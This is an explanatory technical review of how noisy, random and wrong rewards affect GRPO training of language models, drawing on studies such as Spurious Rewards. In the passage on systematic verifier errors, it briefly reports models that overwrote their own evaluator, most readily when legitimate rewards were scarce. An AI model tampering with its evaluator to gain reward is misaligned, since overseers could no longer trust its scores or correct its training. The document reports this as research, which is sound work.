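$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{J\sqrt{s(1-s)}}, \qquad q = s(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-s)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

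With both error rates at 10% and a success rate s of 0.01, q is 0.108. The noisy standard deviation is 0.310 and the clean one is 0.0995, so the slowdown is 0.310 / (0.8 × 0.0995), or about 3.9. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates, and its last column keeps J at 0.8 but makes every error a false negative.

| Success rate s | Groups of 16 with no right answer | Share of rewards that are right (FPR and FNR 10%) | Slowdown (FPR and FNR 10%) | Slowdown (FPR 0, FNR 20%) |
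|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 69% | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 85% | 8% | 3.9 | 1.12 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.9% | 12 | 1.12 |

These are speeds at a single moment, and the slowdown shrinks as the model improves. Going from s = 0.01 to s = 0.5 takes about 2.3 times as long in total as it would with clean rewards, and starting from s = 0.001 takes about six times as long.

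The rule of thumb that noise slows learning by 1/J would give 1.25 in every row of the fourth column. The rest of the slowdown comes from GRPO's division by σ. At s = 0.01, clean rewards hardly vary, so a rare right answer gets an advantage of about 10. False positives widen the spread and cut that advantage to about 2.9, even when the verifier judges the answer correctly. Gupta and Joshi note that J is the exact factor for algorithms that only subtract the mean, but those algorithms never give rare successes the extra weight, and they receive the same poor information. The correlation between reward and correctness, which is the inverse of the slowdown, falls from 0.8 at s = 0.5 to 0.26 at s = 0.01 and 0.08 at s = 0.001, whatever the algorithm.

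In this theory, false positives harm a weak model more than false negatives do. At s = 0.01, the slowdown is about 1.1 if all the errors are false negatives, but 5.1 if they are all false positives (FPR 20%, FNR 0). Most of a weak model's answers are wrong, so accepting a fifth of the wrong ones matters much more than rejecting a fifth of the few right ones. The 3B coding runs of Rad and colleagues, which began at about 13% accuracy, fit this pattern. At J = 0.3, the model gained more with false negatives alone than with false positives alone.

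At s = 0.99 the two figures are reversed, and false negatives do more harm. But a model that already solves a problem 99% of the time has little left to learn from it, so the delay matters less.

### What the calculation leaves out

The equation assumes very large groups. Averaging the GRPO update over all possible groups of 16, still at s = 0.01, gives smaller slowdowns.

| Errors (J = 0.8) | Slowdown, very large groups | Slowdown, groups of 16 |
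|---|---|---|
| FPR 10%, FNR 10% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| FPR 0, FNR 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| FPR 20%, FNR 0 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

The gap narrows mainly because the clean run does worse in small groups. Most groups contain no right answer, and a lone right answer among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or 3.9, instead of 10. False negatives do more harm than the equation predicts, because a single one can remove the only rewarded right answer in a group. If the verifier rejects half of all right answers, the share of groups with a rewarded right answer falls from 15% to 8%. False positives still do more harm than false negatives, but the slowdowns of 4 and 12 apply to groups much larger than those in most experiments.

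Average speed also doesn't show what happens in groups without a right answer. With clean rewards, these groups leave the model unchanged. With an FPR of 10%, 81% of them contain at least one rewarded answer, so the update favours some wrong answers over others at random, which can disturb a short run.

The calculation also assumes the same error rates for easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Such a verifier would reject the largest share of a weak model's correct answers on the hardest problems, where the model has the fewest. These rates were measured on a fixed set of answers, so how often this happens during training is unknown.

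Systematic errors can also change during training. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, one verifier rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned almost normally. Another verifier accepted any number close enough to the correct one, and its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so the models had little to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run.

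It is unclear whether weak models suffer more from systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. But they also describe models that could overwrite their own evaluator and did so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce, as they usually are for a weak model.

### Why long solutions lower the success rate so sharply

Small differences in skill can produce very large differences in s, the probability that a model's solution is right. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, s is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. At 80% per step, s is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. If the reward model rewards 10% of wrong answers and fails to reward 10% of right ones, over half of the first model's rewards go to right answers, but fewer than a tenth of the second model's do.

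Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the multiplicative barrier in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. In their example, a model with a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, while one with a 70% chance per step solves it 17% of the time. Improving single steps can thus make a seemingly impossible problem solvable.

The researchers tested the idea with four artificial algebras, including a simplified cipher machine and a system of knitting instructions, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on problems of two to five steps. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 tries before training, 22.6% became solvable (a success rate of at least 12.5%). The average success rate on these newly solved problems was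 about 60%. Multiplying a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Failing 128 times does not prove that s was zero, since a true success rate of up to about 2.3% is compatible with that result. Some of the gain may also have come from the single-step problems teaching the unfamiliar notation and the required answer format. The product rule assumes that errors on different steps are independent. Real success rates can be higher or lower than the product, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, while one that has misunderstood a rule will probably repeat it.

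### Starting with easier problems

Easier problems give a model successes to learn from, and some of what it learns can carry over to harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on a path-finding task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025). The model reads a list of links in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path, either before or after training with Dr. GRPO.

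Three more elaborate methods also failed, two that gave credit to individual steps and one that encouraged varied answers. Giving credit to steps doesn't avoid the problem, because one step can be judged better than another only if some attempts that continue from it succeed. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

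When Prakash and Buvanesh filled half of the training set with graphs that had five branches of five nodes each, the model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graphs too. Much easier graphs did not help. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, and when each branch had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts worked, so a developer may not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

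Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, favour a gradual shift from easy to hard problems over an even mix. Their method sorts problems into four levels and makes the harder ones more common during training. They found that easy problems help at first but must then be phased out, or the model learns shortcuts that work only on them. The trained models solved problems that the untrained models had failed even with many tries. They also proved that a well-chosen sequence can need fewer samples in total than training directly on the hard task.

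A curriculum fails if its first stage is too hard. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a curriculum whose "easy" problems had eight variables. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct learned nothing from them, but the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B succeeded, and learned faster than it did from five-variable problems. The smaller model presumably had a higher success rate on these problems, which mattered more than its size.

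Another way to make a problem easier is to supply part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gave the model the first part of a reference solution and had it complete the rest. The model's success rate rose almost steadily with the length of the part supplied, and many problems that had given no useful signal became learnable. This is expected given the multiplicative barrier, since the model has fewer steps to get right. For the model that gets 80% of steps right, supplying 10 of the 20 steps raises s from about 0.01 to 0.11.

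### Leaving out problems that are too hard

Developers can also drop the problems that a model almost never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models solved them in eight tries. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, and the hardest ones helped least. Training on only the easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full set.

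Training on the hardest problems harmed the model in some runs, partly because a rare success may be a lucky guess. On one geometry problem, a model answered 40 without any working and earned the reward because 40 was correct. Even a perfect answer checker would have rewarded it. Where sound solutions are rare, lucky guesses make up more of the successes, and GRPO gives each of them a large advantage.

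Rewriting the hard problems made them more useful. The new versions gave the original answer and asked the model to recover one of the numbers in the question. Training on these raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 68.4%. Training on the full set reached 72.2%, but the rewritten problems gave better results on three of the four other tests.

Difficulty filters depend on the verifier, so false positives can distort their results. With an FPR of 10%, a problem that the model never solves has a 57% chance of showing at least one "success" in eight tries. A developer who knows the error rates can estimate the true success rate as s = (q − FPR)/J, where q is now the observed share of rewarded answers. But eight tries are too few for a precise estimate, so a filter needs more tries or a cut-off well above the false positive rate.

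### Sampling larger groups

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare success. At s = 0.01, raising the group size from 16 to 64 increases the chance of at least one right answer from 15% to 47%. A larger group also gives a better estimate of how hard the problem is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examined problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved exactly once in eight tries. With 128 tries, the success rate was below one in eight for 24 of 50 problems from one mathematics training set and 15 of 50 from another. The groups of eight made those harder problems look easier than they were, and so gave their rare right answers too little weight.

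The extra rollouts take more computation, and the gains soon shrink. *Search-E1* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions using a search tool. Cutting the group size from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, while raising it to eight added only 0.1 points and took 46% more time. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on 7B models. Models trained with groups of 32 learned the most from each problem, but smaller groups worked better when computation was limited.

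With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups can even be worse, because there are fewer of them. At s = 0.01, 1,600 rollouts yield about 15 groups with a right answer with groups of 16, and about 12 with groups of 64. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw a larger difference in their puzzle world. Where the switch was most common, nine runs in ten learned it with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, compared with three in ten with groups of 64. A medium size is not always safest either. On Qwen2.5-7B, *F-GRPO* (2026) found that groups of 8 made rare right solutions less likely than groups of 2 or 32 did.

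Larger groups do little to offset false positives, because the share of rewards that go to right answers doesn't depend on group size. At a success rate of s = 0.01, increasing the group size from 16 to a very large number makes the average push towards right answers 2.7 times stronger with clean rewards, but only about 15% stronger when both error rates are 10%. At those same error rates, giving the same model easier problems, with s = 0.2, raises the share of rewards that go to right answers from 8% to 69%.

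## Are gains under random or wrong rewards gains in reasoning?

The learning equation of Rad and colleagues predicts that a model will merely drift if its reward carries no information about correctness (J = 0). But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, with rewards decided by coin flips, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. Most of the noise experiments described so far used Qwen models, so their gains may also depend less on the reward than they appear to.

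### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained a model with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and compared five reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | the right answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 | 76.5% |
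| Wrong labels | the same majority answer, but only on problems where it was marked wrong | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | any answer, with a 50% chance | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | any answer in a box | +13.8 | 63.2% |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so under coin-flip rewards, if most rewarded answers are right, most penalized ones are right too. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain the gains. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random also brought gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

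The gains from random or wrong rewards were much smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong labels each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, the four substitutes for correct labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct labels did clearly better. Differences of a point or two are not meaningful on such small tests.

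Other model families rarely benefited. OLMo2-7B, an open research model, improved substantially only with correct labels, and Llama models stayed flat or got worse under most of the substitute rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B and 7B gained from wrong labels and from the format reward, but not clearly from coin flips. The coin-flip result fits the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-7B when they flipped half of its rewards.

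Small models also benefited less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after 100 steps and gained 4.9 points on AMC, a set of school competition problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from pretraining that random rewards can bring out.

### Old habits and a page of Latin

Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 and then makes up the program's output, since it can't run code. These answers are right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

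Shao and colleagues confirmed the effect without training by making each model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for the 7B model and 24.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but fell by 28.6 points for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* accepts that making the habit of using Python more common can raise scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills.

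Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. Rewarding the model for avoiding repetition also raised its scores. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, so almost any pressure to finish an answer can raise their scores.

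The prompt also lowered the starting score. With the default prompt, a program could extract a final answer from only 78.9% of the responses. The untrained model scored 63.2% with Zeng and colleagues' prompt, and 68.8% when Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before the question. Measured from 68.8%, the gain is 9.7 points with correct labels, 4.7 with wrong labels and 2.0 with coin-flip rewards, while training with the format reward ends 5.6 points lower.

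This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because the Latin prompt was the one that scored highest of five on the same test. Each score also has a margin of error of about 4 points. Still, the comparison leaves little of the random-reward gain to explain. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, lists *Spurious Rewards* first among papers with doubtful starting scores.

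All four alternatives to the default prompt gave higher scores, so this model seems to have started in an unusually poor state. Drift might therefore help it, because random changes would be more likely to raise its scores than to lower them. A model without such an easy improvement available would tend to get worse, as the Llama models often did.

### Clipping as a hidden signal

Shao and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism based on clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates (eight in these runs) from one batch of rollouts. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the batch began, clipping stops positive advantages from raising it further, but negative advantages can still lower it.

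This limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never restricts its increase. Under random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability would cancel on average without clipping. Clipping leaves a small bias towards what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Python.

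To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Without it, the average probability of the model's tokens stayed level instead of rising, and accuracy did not reliably improve. But the test was inconclusive. Two of the methods avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, so those runs had an eighth as many updates. The third switched clipping off, and its results varied widely between random seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

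Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs, which show that random rewards can raise this model's score without clipping. The factor compares the typical sizes of the two parts, but under random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and largely cancels over many updates, while a small bias that always points the same way adds up.

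Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers, consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so Chen and colleagues conclude that lower entropy doesn't by itself explain the gains.

### A test the model may have seen

Memorized test problems could also explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for this by giving a model the first 60% of a problem and letting it continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none and correctly answered 2.0%.

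Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model that Lv and colleagues used, reproduced 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, so some of its high scores in their runs could come from memory.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also describes training on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse at mathematics. This result is compatible with contamination but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in many ways. The Python habit or a better answer format might be less useful on the arithmetic.

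Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization in the trained model by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. As training with wrong labels continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose.

They also copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where this restored the right answers. They traced the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered scores on the contaminated tests.

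Yan and colleagues chose their examples in a somewhat circular way. They treated problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, although better formatting could also have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Their control, LiveMathBench, suggests that this happens. Accuracy on it rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think the model had learned to set out its solutions better.

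Contamination is unlikely to explain every gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems in some versions of OLMo2-7B saved during its earlier training.

### Fewer harmful accidents in stronger models

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on the model's strength. If most of the model's answers are right, rewards assigned by coin flip will rarely go to wrong ones.

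Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right answers exceed the group's mean reward by a combined total of

$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right)$$

Chen and colleagues define the damage from random rewards as the loss from this total. For a group of G answers, n of them right, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, that is 4 if half the answers are right, but only 1.75 if 14 are right. They also show that in stronger models, more of the damage comes from right answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong answers that earn a reward.

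This explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. The average damage equals the original total, so the average push towards right answers is zero, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 right answers as for 14.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that random rewards can also improve models outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. That run collapsed around step 150, but a run with clipping produced a similar gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have seen the test problems in training, improved less. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's strength matters more than contamination.

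However, the Llama model's starting score was low. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 89.1% on MATH-500 for the same model when it was allowed much longer answers, far above its score even after Chen and colleagues trained it. They limited answers in training to 8,192 tokens, so the model may mainly have learned to finish sooner.

The three explanations can all be true at once. A model could have some answers memorized, write others in a format the checker can't read, and have useful habits that become more common with training. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

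### Wrong labels that were right

The gain from wrong labels is even harder to reconcile with the theory than the gain from random rewards. A wrong label makes the verifier reject every right answer, so J can't be positive, and the model should learn nothing at best. Shao and colleagues suggested that the model improved because many wrong labels were close to the truth and because it still had to give a readable answer to earn the reward.

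Zhu and Kang found a simpler reason: many of the supposedly wrong labels were right. They checked 20 by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match the same answer written in a different form. They then used GPT-5 Pro, a large OpenAI model, to list every valid answer to each problem. After comparing the labels with these lists, they removed 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems.

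The original set therefore contained about 2,500 problems that were probably labelled correctly. That could be more than enough to matter, since Shao and colleagues report a gain of 26.0 points from training on one correctly labelled problem.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong labels. Compared with a model trained on correct labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, and did worse on some tests. In the runs by Shao and colleagues, the model trained on wrong labels had scored about 10 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained with this format reward.

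The removed labels may not explain the whole difference, because Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times as high. A run on the original labels with the same settings would separate the two effects. But the comparison with the format reward doesn't depend on the earlier study. It indicates that the model could have gained as much by learning where to put its answer as it did from wrong labels. The runs by Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues lacked this comparison.

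The losses grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. A loss of 1.5 points could be chance on any one test, but accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Answers were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels. On AIME, the average answer length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang see this as a sign of weaker reasoning, though length alone is poor evidence.

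### Why a fixed wrong label differs from a coin flip

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. The model answers 12 in half of its rollouts, 15 in 30% of them, and other numbers in the rest. If random errors reverse 30% of the verdicts, right answers get an average advantage of +0.4 and wrong ones −0.4. Such errors average out over many steps.

If the label is 15, only rollouts that answer 15 earn a reward. Their advantage is +1.53, and the advantage for every other answer, including 12, is −0.65. The next pass through the data favors 15 again, so the error doesn't average out. As 15 becomes more common, the model earns more reward and moves further from the right answer.

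The damage can also spread to other problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced these wrong labels itself, so many probably come from mistakes it makes repeatedly, such as misreading a type of question. Rewarding such a mistake on one problem would make it more likely on similar ones. Training made only three passes through the data, so this may have done more harm than memorizing individual labels.

The training records fit this account. The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, because it already tended to give those answers. Its entropy was also 9% lower.

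When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. In theory, though, labels that the model almost never produces should do less harm, because most groups would then have no effect. The drop may have occurred because the few answers that matched the labels were lucky guesses, which GRPO reinforces strongly when rewards are rare. These random labels differ from the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, where every answer had the same chance of a reward.

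Human errors in real data also stay the same on every training pass. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries, and found that 62% needed correction. They trained five models on the original and corrected versions, with ten passes through each. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The models had 32B to 685B parameters, so the result shows that bad labels hurt large models too, but it doesn't show how much a 3B model would lose.

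### Does training add abilities or only sharpen them?

Even with perfect labels, a higher score might not mean that a model has learned to solve anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with many tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

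Suppose, for example, that a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 10% chance per try. Its pass@1 is 8%, but its pass@64 is almost 80%. After training, it solves 50 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, while its pass@64 has fallen to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

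One reply is that a high pass@k can reflect luck. A model that guesses the right answer 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They find that, by this measure, the trained model keeps its advantage as k grows.

Other replies come from tests where the base model has less relevant knowledge. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training on random arithmetic with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance above the base model's estimated ceiling. Wang and colleagues found that after training on single steps, their models could solve some longer problems they had failed in all 128 earlier tries. These tasks were artificial, though, and leave more room for new learning than school mathematics does for a model already trained on large amounts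 of it.

Zhu and Kang's results suggest that label quality matters here too. Their model trained on correct labels had a pass@k 4.6 to 16.6 points higher than the alternatives, including the base model. The model trained on wrong labels beat the base model only at k = 1, and fell up to 6.1 points behind with more tries. A bad reward can thus raise pass@1, the usual measure, while reducing the number of problems a model can solve. The base model might still overtake the one trained on correct labels at larger k than was tested.

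### Thirteen parameters

Perhaps the strongest evidence that training mainly brings out existing abilities is how little of the model has to change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and trained only 13 new numbers. Each number controls how far the existing weight matrices shift in a fixed direction, so a few numbers can adjust the whole network. Together they take up 26 bytes, far too little to store new mathematical knowledge.

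With GRPO and correct rewards, this model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Morris and colleagues describe this as a rise from 76%, but their results table lists 88.2% for the untrained 7B model and 76.0% for the 3B model. The gain from 88.2% is less than 4 points. The results on harder tests are more informative.

| Model | Trained parameters | Average on six mathematics tests | Share of the full gain |
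|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 40.3% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | all | 55.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 32.7% | |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 37.1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 45.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | all | 48.0% | 100% |

Two-thirds of the 7B model's gain therefore came from an adjustment that could hardly have taught it anything new. The adjustment could have changed how long the model worked on a problem, how it formatted its answer or which of its existing methods it used. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, did much worse with 13 parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues argue that imitation forces a model to learn every detail of the solutions, while a reward only indicates which of the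 model's own answers were better.

If most of the gain requires so little information, that helps explain why models tolerate so much random error in their rewards. But the 3B model got less than a third of its gain from 16 parameters, so the smaller model needed a larger adjustment. Llama models also needed more parameters than Qwen models on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiment doesn't rule out that the rest of the gain came from new learning, or that longer training on unfamiliar tasks could produce new learning.

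Models' internal activity also shows existing features changing in strength. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, such as one that is active during basic computation. Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning, while training on hard problems strengthened features for complex reasoning and weakened those for computation. The study used the same set of features throughout training, so it was well suited to detecting changes in strength but poorly suited to finding entirely new features.

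Training on easy problems with correct rewards strengthened the model's features for computation and for answering directly, and weakened those for deliberate reasoning. It still brought small, stable gains in accuracy, even though the model was relying less on the kind of reasoning that the training is supposed to teach.

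## Does earlier training matter more than size?

Qwen models have tolerated noise better than Llama models in most of the experiments so far, even when the Llama model was larger, as in the mathematics runs by Lv and colleagues. Two studies from 2026 examine whether earlier training explains such differences. Rahman and colleagues trained models of 1.5B to 8B parameters with wrong labels, then changed the earlier training of a 3B Llama model to see whether it would tolerate them better. Mao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to 37 checkpoints of one 7B model, saved at different points in its pretraining. In both studies, models of the same size responded very differently to the same rewards.

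### Wrong labels in three subjects

Rahman and colleagues used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B and 3B, mathematics-specialized versions of 1.5B and 7B, and instruction-tuned Llama models of 3B and 8B. They sampled 16 answers from each model to every problem in a set covering mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept the problems that model solved between 1 and 15 times, with about equal numbers from each level of difficulty. Every model therefore started with a similar success rate on its own training problems, so the differences are unlikely to have arisen because some models began with too few right answers.

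The researchers corrupted the labels for a chosen share of 2,048 problems. For each of these, they sampled 96 answers from the model and replaced the correct label with the most common wrong answer. They then ran GRPO for 496 steps, or about 15 passes through the set, keeping the same wrong labels throughout.

With up to 30% wrong labels, most models finished close to their results with correct labels. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even at 70%, while the Llama models did worse at 50% and above. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did worse at 50% and above on the graph puzzles, which pretraining text seldom includes. Tolerance for wrong labels therefore seems to depend on how well earlier training covered the subject.

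Measured by average error rates, corrupting 70% of the labels leaves very little signal. If right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the problems, and 30% of the wrong answers to relabelled problems match the new label, right answers are rewarded only 9 percentage points more often than wrong ones (J = 0.09). With a 43% match, J is 0. The Qwen models may have learned anyway because correct labels reward methods that work on many problems, while each wrong label rewards a mistake that may not carry over to other problems. Clipping can't have added a signal, because the researchers made only one update per batch.

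Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight correctly labelled science problems raised its MATH-500 score by 32.3 points. Training it on eight mathematics problems raised the score by 32.1 points according to the main results, or 42.6 according to an appendix. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned ways of reasoning that transfer between subjects. The model might also have learned to finish its answers and put them in a box, as both prompts required.

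Wrong labels can also teach a model to use the required format, but the Llama models had less to gain from this because Meta had already tuned them to follow instructions. The researchers chose those versions because the Llama base models didn't reliably use the format. They did not include a run that rewarded any boxed answer, so it is unclear how much of the Qwen models' tolerance of wrong labels came from learning the format.

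A comparison within the Qwen family avoids mixing base and instruction-tuned models. The researchers removed the labels and rewarded whichever answer was most common among 16 samples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, which has twice as many parameters but less mathematical pretraining, improved briefly in science and then collapsed. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions, because unanimous answers always earned the full reward. On a question about a sugar solution, its working reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0.

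### How soon the reward stops rising

The models most easily harmed by wrong labels were also the quickest to reach their highest training reward. Rahman and colleagues call this reward saturation, and they define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. If the reward peaks at 0.90, the model saturates when the reward first reaches 0.891.

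The saturation figures below come from runs with correct labels and only eight problems, not from the runs with wrong labels.

| Model | Saturation step, mathematics | Saturation step, science | MATH-500 gain by saturation, after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 268 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 161 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 61 | 10.8 points |

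The Llama model, twice the size of the others, was the first to master the eight problems but improved least on new ones. It needed at least 512 problems to generalize well, while the Qwen models did about as well in mathematics with eight problems as with 2,048. The two Qwen models have the same architecture and size, but one kept improving for longer, probably because it had been trained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text.

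The runs with wrong labels suggest that fast saturation reflects memorization. Models generally earned less training reward as the share of wrong labels rose, because they kept giving answers that the labels rejected. In mathematics, however, the Llama model earned almost the same reward at every noise level. It learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, and its accuracy on new problems suffered.

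Rahman and colleagues recommend checking whether the training reward has levelled off while accuracy on other problems stays flat, since further reinforcement learning is then unlikely to help. There is less evidence that the step at which the reward levels off predicts how well a model tolerates noise. That evidence comes from seven combinations of model and subject, and most of those that levelled off quickly involve Llama models, which differ from Qwen models in many other ways.

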